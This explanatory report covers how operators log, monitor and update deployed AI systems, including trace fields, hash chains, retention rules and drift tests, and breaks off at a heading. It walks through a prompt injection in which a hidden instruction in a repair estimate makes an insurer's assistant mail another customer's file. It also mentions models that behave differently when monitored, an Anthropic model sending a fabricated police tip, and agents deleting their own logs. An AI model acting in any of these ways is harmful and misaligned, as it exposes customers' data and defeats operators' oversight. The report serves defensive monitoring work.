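# Logging, monitoring and updating deployed AI systems for security

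## What operators of AI systems need to observe, and why

The work of securing an artificial intelligence (AI) system continues after its release, because people use it in ways nobody foresaw, attackers probe it, the data it receives shift, and its makers keep changing it. The people who run the system, its operators, therefore keep logs, which are stored and time-stamped records of events such as a request, an answer or a change of settings. They also run monitors, which are rules, statistical tests or other models that check the logs or live traffic and raise alerts. When operators find a problem, they issue an update. These practices apply to a bank's fraud-scoring model as much as to a chatbot, but they matter most for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a browser or a database.

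*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers now commonly test a system before release, but mostly in controlled settings that leave out much of what real users do. Some models can also tell a test from real use, so they may behave differently when tested.

### The parts of a deployed system

Suppose an insurance company puts a chat assistant on its website. The assistant is built around a model, which takes in text and produces text. The insurer starts every conversation with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that customers do not normally see. Filters check the model's inputs and outputs. Tools let the model look up a claim or send an email. Serving software loads the model onto the machines, queues requests and fixes settings such as how much randomness goes into each answer. Users are also part of the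 system, because their behaviour determines much of what it does.

Three parties together run the system. The developer trained the model, the host runs it on its own machines, and the deployer (here the insurer) built it into a product. One company may fill several of these roles. For example, a laboratory that sells access to its own model over the internet is both developer and host.

Each party can observe different things. The developer knows the model's weights (its numerical parameters), training data and test results. If it also hosts the model, it receives every request, including the system prompt, but it cannot tell who the deployer's customer was or, if the deployer is an insurer, whether the claim was paid. A host that only rents out machines can monitor processor load, network traffic and serving software versions, but its contract may forbid it to read the conversations. The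 deployer knows its customers, its own prompt and filters, and what its tools did, and it is the first to receive complaints. It cannot inspect the internals of a rented model, and it may depend on the supplier's announcements to learn that the model has changed.

Rao and colleagues collected complaints about a lack of information from several parties in this chain. Developers do not know how people use their model unless a deployer monitors the use and passes the information on. Deployers cannot see what outside applications do with their data. Some companies do not even know which AI systems their own staff use, because employees put work questions to AI services through personal accounts. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that policy is harder to make when these parties share little information, because nobody can easily work out which risks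 are likely or serious.

### Attack, misuse and failure

An attack works against the system. A claimant uploads a repair estimate in which he has hidden instructions to the assistant, and the assistant follows them and mails him another customer's file. (This is prompt injection: text in a model's input, often inside a document or web page, that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions.) In misuse the system works as built and the trouble lies in the user's purpose, as when someone gets the assistant to draft letters for defrauding pensioners. A failure needs no villain at all. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and the tip went unnoticed for 72 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

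The same output can have different causes. If an assistant sends out the wrong file, an attacker may have planted an instruction, a dishonest employee may have asked for the file, or the model may have confused two customers with similar names. The operator would need to close a security hole in the first case, suspend an account in the second and correct the model in the third. Operators need the input and the intermediate steps to distinguish these cases, so an operator who keeps only the outputs cannot tell which remedy to choose.

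American agencies have begun to write the distinction into their guidance. In 2026, the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* ("super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI). It separates a cybersecurity incident, in which a system is the target, from a control incident, in which an agent is the source. A control incident requires significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies or safeguards. An action that follows from a prompt injection counts as instructed, so it is not a control incident. One event can be both kinds of incident, for instance when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to.

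In the TechRadar article, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls this definition a blind spot. The criticism is fair, at least for someone looking at an alert, because the investigation has to establish whether anybody instructed the agent, and the operator must contain the damage before knowing the answer. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a revised response guide that would cover both kinds of incident, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

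### Why ordinary software monitoring is not enough

Most faults in a conventional web service produce a recognisable error, such as a database timeout or a server error code, which monitoring tools count and report to an engineer. A model that invents a clause in an insurance policy returns it with the same success code as a correct answer, in about the same time and in equally fluent prose. In *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre asked designers to work out how they would notice a sudden rise in a model's error rate, and warned that they could not rely on the model to detect it.

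Security products have a similar gap. More than 400 people took part in a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. Participants reported that tools that monitor networks, individual computers and logins may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises the workshop.

The other problem is that language models usually pick each next word, or piece of a word, by a weighted random draw, so the same question can bring different answers. Suppose the insurer's assistant gives a harmful answer to a certain question once in a thousand times. A tester who asks the question a hundred times before release has roughly a 10% chance of seeing the harmful answer (1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095). If 50,000 customers then ask it, about 50 will get that answer. An investigator who tries to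 reproduce the event afterwards has the same low odds as the tester, a problem ExecutiveGov lists among the obstacles to forensic work on AI. A record made at the time is therefore often the only good evidence of what a model did.

Older monitoring tools remain useful. By about 2008, software teams had settled on automated checks throughout development and release, which they later extended to machine learning. These checks catch outages and overload, though Rao and colleagues judge that they cover only a small part of what advanced systems need. Usage counts can also help reveal security problems. Companies pay for language models by the token, a word or piece of a word, and in October 2026 CISA and four allied agencies advised them to include token counts in their security monitoring. An unusual spike may mean that someone is deliberately running up the bill or that data are leaving the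 organisation, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance*.

### The four duties of 2023

In November 2023 the NCSC and CISA published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* with agencies from 16 other countries, including the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023). The guidelines cover design, development, deployment and operation. The section on operation sets out four duties for the provider, meaning whoever puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name.

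1. *Monitor the system's behaviour.* The provider measures outputs and performance so that it can observe both sudden and gradual changes that affect security. It should be able to identify intrusions, and also natural drift, a change over time in the inputs or in what counts as a right answer to them.
2. *Monitor its inputs.* Within the limits of privacy law, the provider logs requests and prompts, so that it can audit the system and investigate a compromise or misuse. It may also look for inputs unlike those the system was built for, or inputs that someone has crafted to mislead it.
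3. *Secure the updates.* Updates arrive automatically by default, through a secure procedure. Because a change to data, model or prompt can change behaviour, the provider treats a major update like a new version and tests it accordingly. It gives customers early access and lets them stay on a numbered version while they check the new one.
4. *Collect and share lessons.* The provider joins information-sharing communities, allows researchers to look for and report weaknesses, and publishes bulletins where the wider community needs to know.

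The agencies also ask providers to treat logs as sensitive data and to give customers good audit logs at no extra charge. Users, including companies that build on someone else's model, seldom have the visibility or expertise to judge the risks. The agencies therefore want the supplier of each AI component to take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain, and to tell them plainly about any risk it cannot remove.

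These duties are sensible, but they don't specify how long a provider should keep logs, what error rate is acceptable for a monitor or how large a change should trigger an investigation. Later documents have mostly added detail and covered new kinds of system. The 2023 text is one of two foundations of a European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. In May 2026 the cyber agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published guidance on agents, with over 100 recommendations. The agencies count rigorous monitoring among the "essential prerequisites" for adopting such systems, according to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*.

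### What practitioners say they lack

NIST AI 800-4, which Rao and colleagues published in March 2026, is the fullest account of how far practice has kept up. They began with 23 papers and a draft list of monitoring categories, for which they also queried three language models. In April and May 2025 they held three workshops, one for federal staff, one for invited outside experts and a large one for members of NIST's AI consortium. Meanwhile they expanded the set to 87 papers by following citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. The report gives total attendance as over 250, although its figures for the separate workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216.

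This is evidence about what informed people find difficult. It is not a measurement of how often monitoring fails, and since the literature review stopped in June 2025 it catches only the beginning of the wide use of agents. As a map of the subject it is useful all the same. The six categories, with the main difficulties under each, are these:

| Category | Question | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|
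| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Detecting drift; too few reliable right answers to compare with |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Little knowledge of who the users are and what they intend |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Models that behave differently when they detect monitoring |
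| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Little tracking of breaches of the terms of service; a changing patchwork of rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Harms too diffuse to show up in single incidents |

Security comes up more in the papers than in the workshops, where participants talked comparatively more about human factors. The categories also overlap. A sudden fall in accuracy looks like a functionality problem until someone discovers that an attacker caused it, so a security team that monitors only the security category will miss some attacks.

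One problem Rao and colleagues found across all six was a lack of trusted standards. Participants did not know of any agreed methods or vetted tools. Some said it was often unclear what to monitor, and one said there was no plan for responding to anomalies. They reported these gaps a year and a half after the guidelines told providers to monitor behaviour and inputs. Standards are lacking partly because a good measure for one use may be worthless for another, which makes a universal standard hard to write.

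Operators also have limited visibility, a problem that goes beyond the split between developer, host and deployer. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. A deployer that rents a model usually lacks it too.

The third gap, in information sharing, is as much about incentives as technique. Participants were unsure where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to ordinary software vulnerabilities. Public databases of AI incidents use different criteria. Companies regard much of the relevant information as proprietary and have little to gain from admitting to an incident. Even companies willing to share their logs may be prevented by privacy promises to business customers. Monitoring also costs money, especially for agents on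 long tasks, and customers do not always want to pay for it.

NIST has responded with plans to revise its guidance on incident response and to examine what changes its guidance on log management needs for AI. It has set no deadlines, MeriTalk reports.

### Rare harms and false alarms

Even an operator with full visibility and a good standard would run into a problem of arithmetic. Three quantities describe how well a monitor works. Its true positive rate is the share of bad cases that it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. Its precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. The first two are properties of the monitor on a given kind of traffic, while precision depends also on how common the bad cases are:

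precision = (true positive rate × bad cases) / (true positive rate × bad cases + false positive rate × harmless cases)

A service might receive 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. If its monitor has a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, it flags 99 of the harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about 1% of the roughly 10,100 alerts are correct, so the monitor's precision is about 1%. At five minutes per alert, reviewing one day's alerts would take about 840 hours, or more than 100 reviewers working eight hours each.

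A more sensitive monitor would hardly help, because even a true positive rate of 100% would leave the precision at about 1%. Precision here depends mainly on the false positive rate. If that rate fell to one in 100,000, with the rest unchanged, about half the alerts would be correct. An operator can come close to the same result by running a slower, more careful check on only the flagged requests. If that check also catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it leaves 98 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, when a request that misleads one may well mislead the other.

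The precision an operator needs depends on how it responds to alerts. Bengio and colleagues list the possible responses: logging the event, filtering or altering the content, flagging it for attention, triggering a failsafe, and shutting the system down. A precision of 1% may be enough for keeping a fuller log of a conversation, but it is not enough for closing a customer's account.

The operator in the example knows that 100 requests are harmful, but a real operator would not know the number. It can estimate precision by reading alerts, but the true positive rate also depends on the harmful requests that raised no alert, and these are hard to find. If the monitor misses half of the harmful requests, 50 a day, a reviewer who reads 10,000 unflagged requests at random has about a 5% chance of finding even one. Operators therefore have to measure the true positive rate on test cases they create,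 and the result holds only to the extent that real attackers and abusers resemble the test. The shortage of reliable labels that Rao and colleagues list under functionality is therefore also a security problem.

### The cycle of operation

An operator's work on a running system is a cycle of five steps: record, detect, investigate, change and share. NIST, NSA and CISA divide incident handling in a similar way, into preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting, though they write mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The steps depend on each other. Operators can investigate only what has been recorded. Once a person has investigated and judged an alert, the operator can use it as a labelled example to tune the monitor. A change to the model or its prompt may fix one fault and introduce another, and it also alters what counts as normal, so the operator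 has to measure the baseline again. A report that one operator shares may give another its first reason to search its own logs for the same problem.

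## What is recorded, and how the record is kept trustworthy

Engineers usually choose which data to log months before anything goes wrong. They have storage costs in mind and often accept a logging tool's default settings. For AI systems, common defaults leave out much of what investigators need.

### The layers of a record

The outermost layer of logging is the same as for any online service. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), from the White House budget office (OMB), sets the current minimum for US federal agencies. Their logs must show which account performed an operation, the network addresses at both ends of the connection, which data someone opened, changed or destroyed, and any change in privileges. Clocks must follow a common, traceable time source. If two machines' clocks differ by three seconds, an investigator who merges their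 logs may place an email before the request that caused it.

An AI system adds further layers:

- the full text of inputs and outputs, including the system prompt;
- the documents that the system looked up and passed to the model;
- each tool call, with its arguments and its result;
- each filter decision, including decisions to let something through;
- the exact versions of the model, system prompt and filters, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is.

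CISA published a guide to Vought's memo, the Logging Reference Architecture, on 20 August 2026. It covers most of this list. According to Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, agencies should log user prompts, system prompts, outputs, agents' decisions and actions, and the lineage of the model. (Barmettler's company sells agencies help with compliance.)

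Versions are the easiest layer to neglect, because everybody knows which version is running on the day of the incident. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When the complaint arrives months later, the bank has to establish which fine-tuned model served that customer, which prompt template and settings were active, whether anyone had applied an emergency fix, and who approved it. This information is scattered across experiment trackers, deployment logs, configuration files and email threads. The paper recommends keeping approvals and waivers in the same record as the technical events, because a settings log can show that a filter's threshold went from 0.5 to 0.8 in March but not who agreed to the change or why.

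### A common format

Operators need to record these layers in a format that different tools can read. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring data, provides the closest thing to a shared format. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and an identifier. Each span also includes the identifiers of its trace and of the parent span that triggered it, so software can rebuild the whole task as a tree.

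OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define fields for model calls, document retrieval and tool calls. Some fields, such as the operation name, are required. Others are recommended, including temperature, token counts and `gen_ai.response.model`, which records the model that generated the response. A separate field, `gen_ai.request.model`, records the model that the application requested. The two can differ, as when an application requests `gpt-4` and `gpt-4-0613` generates the response. If the supplier later assigns the name `gpt-4` to a newer version, only `gen_ai.response.model` will show the change.

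OpenTelemetry leaves the most informative fields off by default. These hold the system prompt, input and output messages, search text, retrieved documents, and tool arguments and results. It leaves out prompts and outputs because they are bulky and sensitive, and because staff who may look at response times should not necessarily be able to read customers' conversations. An operator who wants the text can write it directly into the spans, which suits a test environment, or store it separately and put a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, because the operator can then give the text its own access rules.

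OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, gives similar advice in *Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection*, a chapter of its verification standard for AI. It says operators should by default log metadata without the text of prompts or answers. CISA wants prompts and outputs in the log. Storing the text separately can satisfy both, but an operator who installs a standard library and leaves text logging switched off will meet OWASP's rule on text and not CISA's.

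Separate storage also saves space. A model has no memory between calls, so an agent framework commonly resends the whole history at every step, and the input field records it again each time. If an agent makes 50 calls and each adds 4 kilobytes of text, logging every input in full takes 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 5,100 kilobytes, while storing each piece once and referring to it afterwards takes 200 kilobytes.

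Two fields on the list above are missing from OpenTelemetry's set for a model call: the verdict of a separate content filter and a version number for the system prompt. An operator who follows OWASP's chapter has to add both.

The format is also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, reports that version 1.37 renamed the field for the supplier from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name` and replaced one event per message with three fields for the whole exchange, because the many small events were hard to search. The conventions have since moved to their own repository, which TrueFoundry, another vendor, describes as still in development. After an upgrade, an alert rule that looks for the old field name stops matching without producing an error. Operators should record the version of the format along with the data, and test their alerts after changing the version.

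### One incident, entry by entry

In the prompt injection at the insurer, for example, a claims handler asks the assistant to summarise the claimant's repair estimate, and a hidden instruction in the estimate makes the assistant mail another customer's file to an outside address. A full trace of this incident would have eight entries.

| Time | Entry | Main fields | Question nobody can answer without it |
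|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Request | Handler's account, session, network address | Who started the task, and was it really the handler? |
| 10:02:12 | Retrieval | Search text, document ID, fingerprint of the document | Which document carried the instruction? |
| 10:02:13 | Model call 1 | Versions, settings, full input; output asks for a file | Did the instruction reach the model, and which model? |
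| 10:02:16 | Tool call: get file | Argument "customer 2093"; the file | Whose data did the assistant take? |
| 10:02:17 | Model call 2 | Full input; output asks for an email | Did the model choose the recipient, or did other code? |
| 10:02:19 | Filter decision | Filter version, score 0.31, threshold 0.50, "allow" | Did the filter misjudge the email, or did the email bypass it? |
| 10:02:20 | Tool call: send email | Recipient, attachment, mail server's reply | Where did the file go, and did it leave the company? |
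| 10:02:22 | Model call 3 | Answer to the handler: an ordinary summary | Could the handler have noticed anything? |

With the default settings, the investigator would have the names of the two tools, the times, the model and the token counts. These would show that the assistant fetched something and mailed something. The insurer would not know whose file had left and might have to treat every customer the assistant could look up as a possible victim. The token counts give a faint clue. If the input grows from 3,000 tokens in the first model call to 11,000 in the second, a long file probably entered the conversation in between.

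The identifiers that link the spans matter as much as the spans' content. On a busy morning 300 conversations may run at once, and without a shared trace identifier the investigator can match retrievals to emails only by their timestamps.

A document's ID doesn't show whether the content has changed since it was retrieved. OpenTelemetry's format specifies only an ID and a relevance score for each retrieved document. If a claimant uploads an estimate containing a hidden instruction, then replaces it the next day with a clean one under the same name, the ID leads to the clean version. A fingerprint of the content, calculated at retrieval, reveals the swap, and a stored copy preserves the instruction. The operator can also search for the fingerprint in all other traces to find every conversation in which the same document was retrieved. Logging libraries may let operators cut long messages,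 and a hidden instruction on page 14 of an estimate would then be missing from the log even though the model received it.

Even the complete trace shows only that the assistant read the estimate before sending the email, which does not prove that the estimate caused the email. To test this, the investigator can run the same model version with the same prompt and settings a few hundred times, in an isolated copy of the system, with and without the suspicious passage. If the assistant tries to send the email in 60 of 200 runs with the passage and in none of 200 without it, the passage is almost certainly the cause. One rerun proves little because each answer is partly random. Some suppliers accept a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, but according to OpenTelemetry, using the same seed only makes the same result more likely. The test also works only if the supplier still offers the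 old version of the model.

Operators of large systems often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. Sampling works for measuring response times but is nearly useless for catching rare attacks, because an operator who keeps a random 1% of traces has a 99% chance of discarding the trace of any given attack. OpenTelemetry recommends running the function that copies text to separate storage whether or not the sampler keeps the span. This preserves the text, but the span, with its times and links, may still be lost, and the conventions do not yet define a common format for the reference between the two. A better rule than random sampling is to sample harmless-looking questions and keep every trace in which a tool sent, changed or deleted something.

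### What a hash chain proves

An attacker, a dishonest employee or an embarrassed operator may want to change the log afterwards. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It relies on a cryptographic hash function H, which turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint (256 bits in the widely used SHA-256). The same data always give the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data that share one. For each new entry, the logger joins the previous fingerprint to the entry and hashes the result:

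h_i = H(h_(i-1) || entry_i)

Here || means "followed by", and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Because each fingerprint depends on the one before, h_8 depends on all eight entries of the insurer's trace. If somebody later replaces the outside address in the seventh entry with an internal one, anyone who recalculates the chain gets a different h_7 and therefore a different h_8. Deleting, inserting or reordering entries also causes a mismatch.

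The comparison works only if the checker has a copy of h_8 that the attacker could not change. Somebody with full control of the log can alter the seventh entry and recalculate the fingerprints that follow it. For a million one-kilobyte entries, this takes an ordinary computer seconds. Deleting the end of the log is even easier, because the first six entries of a valid chain are also a valid chain. Operators therefore send the latest fingerprint at short intervals to a place outside the attacker's control, such as a third-party timestamping service or a separately managed account. If they send it every minute, an attacker can rewrite about a minute of history without leaving a mismatch.

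The chain, with an outside copy of its latest value, proves that nobody has changed the entries since that copy was made. It does not prove that an entry was true, so if the logger wrote down the wrong recipient, the chain preserves that error. It also does not prove that the logger entered every event, because an event that never reached the log leaves no gap in the sequence of fingerprints. The chain fixes the order in which entries arrived, but the times written in them are only as accurate as the clock.

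To check that the log is complete, an operator has to compare it with records made independently of it. The mail server, for example, keeps its own list of messages, and each message from the assistant should match a tool call in a trace. If the model is rented, the supplier's bill is another independent record. If the supplier charges for 52 million tokens and the traces account for 40 million, some calls probably did not pass through the logger. Small differences are normal because companies count tokens slightly differently, but a gap of 12 million needs an explanation.

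Privacy law may require an operator to erase a customer's text. To allow this without breaking the hash chain, operators usually store the text elsewhere and put only its hash in the chain. The operator should add a random value to the text before hashing it, and delete that value along with the text. Otherwise, somebody could guess short prompts and check each guess against the hash.

Vought's memo introduces such protection late. On its scale from 0 to 4, an agency reaches level 1 by storing its logs and level 2 by also encrypting them in storage. Level 3 also requires encryption in transit and regular hashing of the logs. The memo does not specify where agencies should keep the hashes, although much of their value depends on it.

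### Keeping the record out of the system's reach

If an agent can run commands on the machine that holds its log, the agent or an attacker who has taken control of it can delete the log. An agent may also do this without meaning to hide anything. For example, an agent told to free up disk space may remove the log files because they are large. In practices published in October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to design their controls with the expectation that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises these practices, which include sending agents' network traffic through a monitored gateway. A gateway records each connection even if the agent's own software logs nothing.

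The component that performs an action should write the log entry for it. When the assistant sends an email, the mail tool records the recipient, so the record does not depend on the model's account of what it did. The tool's credentials allow it to add entries but not to read, change or delete them. The log sits in a separate account with different administrators, ideally on storage that prevents deletion before a set date. An alarm goes off when entries stop arriving, since an attacker who cannot edit the log may still be able to cut the connection to it.

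Many logging libraries collect entries in memory and send them in batches, so a crash can erase the last few seconds of the record, which may be the most interesting part. For actions with serious consequences, the tool can write one entry before it acts and another afterwards, and proceed only if the log confirms the first. A fault in the log then stops the service, which an insurer might accept for payments but not for answering questions about opening hours.

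In its logging architecture, CISA treats the logging system itself as a target because a compromise there can prevent attacks from being detected and corrupt evidence, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*. CISA also advises against storing logs only in the analytics platform, because such platforms restructure entries as they take them in, and the original may be lost. If an AI model helping with an investigation summarises 10,000 log entries into a timeline, CISA counts the timeline as derived data, and agencies must be able to trace each statement in it to an original record.

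### Two gaps in practice

The first case concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches and summarises a company's files. When Copilot reads a file for a user, the customer's audit log should record the access. In July 2025 Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found that for certain requests Copilot summarised a file but the log showed no access to it. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025. Korman published an account that month, reporting that Microsoft did not plan to notify customers. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had described the problem a year earlier.

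A hash chain over those logs would have verified, because nobody had altered an entry. For the period before the fix, a customer cannot conclude from an empty log that an employee did not use Copilot to read a file. Customers could hardly have noticed the problem by inspecting the log, since a missing entry looks the same as an event that never happened. They could have found it by planting a file, having the assistant summarise it in many different ways, and checking each time that the entry appeared. Barmettler reports that CISA now wants agencies to build such validation into their logging, so that they discover a failure before an incident exposes it.

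In the second case, logging was available but switched off. Permiso, a cloud security company, reported in October 2024 that thieves had used stolen Amazon Web Services credentials to run language models at the account owners' expense. Amazon's general activity log showed that somebody had called the models. The separate log of prompts and answers was off by default, and none of the victims Permiso had dealt with had enabled it, so they could not tell what the thieves had used the models for. Permiso then exposed a key to one of its own accounts, which had full logging enabled. Within two days it recorded more than 75,000 prompts, most of them for sexual role-play.

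A customer can turn on disabled logging in a few minutes, and Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* tells operators to do so for prompts, completions and filter results. But the customer cannot fix a supplier's faulty logger, and can only test it and keep a second, independent record.

### How long to keep logs, and how fast to search them

A log that takes three weeks to load is of little help during an attack, so Vought's memo sets two periods. Logs must stay searchable for six months, meaning analysts can run detection rules on them at once, and retrievable for a year, which allows for intermediate steps such as copying them back from an archive.

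The previous rule, from 2021, was stricter, requiring 12 months of active storage and 18 months of archive for priority logs, according to Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector*. The government wrote it after several agencies were found to lack the logs they needed to investigate major intrusions such as SolarWinds. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that Congress's audit office found 20 of 23 agencies had missed the August 2023 deadline for the advanced level. Vought's memo describes some of the old requirements as neither feasible nor affordable for most agencies.

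Barmettler points out that under the new rule an agency can reach the advanced level with only three months of searchable logs, although the memo's own minimum is six. An agency could therefore report itself as advanced and still break the rule. Agencies had to submit their plans by 18 November 2026 and must reach the advanced level by early July 2027, 320 days after CISA's publication.

Whether six months is enough depends on how long problems stay hidden. Anthropic's model had sent its fabricated police tip 72 days before anyone noticed, well within six months. If a poisoned document is planted in January and discovered in September, the record of it would already be in the archive, and after a year it may be gone. A service with 10 million requests a day and 8 kilobytes of text per request produces 80 gigabytes a day, or about 29 terabytes a year. Versions, identifiers and fingerprints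 take up a small fraction of that. An operator can keep them for several years and the full text for a shorter time, and can then at least establish which model and which document an old case involved.

NIST's general guide to log management, SP 800-92, dates from 2006, long before companies ran chat assistants and agents. In IR 8621, its November 2026 report on the May workshop, NIST considers updating the guide or adding to it. The new material would cover events in a model's life cycle, monitoring data, provenance and forensic evidence, MeriTalk reports. Workshop participants wanted to preserve prompts and tool records for investigators, but also to protect the sensitive information in them. According to ExecutiveGov, they also wanted contracts to settle who must hand over evidence, because model suppliers and cloud companies may hold the technical records that a deployer needs.

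### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The European Union requires some of this by law for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 12 of the AI Act requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify when a system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, and must help the provider and the deployer monitor it. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification systems, which must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It does not mention hash chains or any other protection against tampering.

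Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep them too. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring, and pricing in life and health insurance. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The insurer's assistant for repair claims would probably not count as high-risk.

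Both retention duties cover only logs under the company's own control, which matters when a company builds on a rented model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked through such a case with the compliance staff of an Italian bank. The company that builds the recruitment system is responsible for its conformity with the Act, but depends on the model's supplier for much of the technical information it needs as evidence. It can log what it sent to the model and what came back. If the supplier changes the model without changing its name or disclosing the details, the builder's logs may meet the legal requirements and still not show what caused an incident.

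## Detecting changes in inputs and performance

With a dependable log, an operator can compare this week's traffic with last month's. A difference may mean that customers want something new, that a data feed has broken or that an attack has begun. The operator can use statistical tests to check for such differences automatically, but which changes the tests can detect depends on whether the operator knows the correct outputs for those inputs.

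### Inputs and right answers

Suppose the insurer also runs a model that scores repair claims for fraud. Let x be what the model receives about a claim, such as the amount, the garage and the type of damage, and let y be the right answer, fraudulent or honest. P(x) describes how common each kind of claim is, and P(y given x) is the probability that a claim of a given kind is fraudulent. A hailstorm changes P(x) because hail claims become more common, though each one may be as likely to be honest as before. If a gang's windscreen claims replace those of honest customers and copy the usual paperwork, P(y given x) changes while the claims look the same.

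Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, call a change in P(x) alone covariate shift and a change in P(y given x) alone concept drift, and they propose a separate test for each. The insurer can test P(x) the same day, because every input is in its log. To test P(y given x), it needs claims with their right answers, known as labels, and an investigator may take three months to establish fraud. Insurers also tend to investigate the claims the model flagged, so they may never discover the frauds it missed. For a chat assistant, there is often no agreed right answer.

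The direct remedy is to pay for some labels. If investigators check 400 claims chosen at random and find that the model was right on 95% of them, its true accuracy is probably within about two percentage points of that figure. Dolin and colleagues recommend that the operator decide beforehand how much accuracy it will tolerate losing, then test whether the loss exceeds that margin. They also warn that an average can hide a sharp drop in accuracy for one group of patients or customers. Medical practice is well behind these recommendations. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found a plan for monitoring after release for only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US regulator.

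### Comparing two samples

Labels are scarce and inputs are plentiful, so most drift monitoring compares inputs. The usual method, a two-sample test, has four steps.

1. The operator picks a reference window, a set of past inputs from a period when the system worked well.
2. It picks a current window, such as the last day or the last 1,000 requests.
3. It calculates a statistic, a single number that grows with the difference between the two windows.
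4. It compares the statistic with a threshold, set so that two windows from unchanged traffic would rarely exceed it.

The reference window can stay fixed or move behind the current one. A moving window adapts to seasonal changes, but it also hides slow change, since each week may differ only slightly from the week before. A fixed window keeps slow change visible but goes out of date, and the operator has to replace it after updating the system.

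For a single numerical column, such as the claim amount, a common choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic:

D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_cur(z)|

F(z) is the share of values in a window that are no larger than z. If 60% of past claims were for €1,000 or less and only 48% of current ones are, the gap at €1,000 is 0.12. D is the largest gap at any value of z. With 1,000 claims in each window, D exceeds about 0.061 by chance only 5% of the time, so a gap of 0.12 is almost certainly a real change. An insurer that tests 50 columns at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms each time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of columns, which here raises the threshold to about 0.087 and makes small changes harder to detect.

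Testing column by column also misses changes in how columns combine. Large claims and claims from new customers may each be as common as ever while large claims from new customers have tripled. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records instead. It uses a kernel k(a, b), a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they grow apart:

MMD² = average k within the reference + average k within the current window − 2 × average k between the two

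If both windows come from the same distribution, records are on average as similar across the windows as within them, and MMD² is close to zero. To set the threshold, the operator can pool the two windows, split the records at random into two groups and recalculate MMD², repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If only 3 of the 1,000 splits give a value as high as the original, chance alone is very unlikely to produce a difference that large.

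An operator has to convert text into numbers before running any of these tests. The operator may use message length, topic, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar lists. The choice matters because the same two samples can look alike in one representation and different in another, as *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) points out.

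### The population stability index

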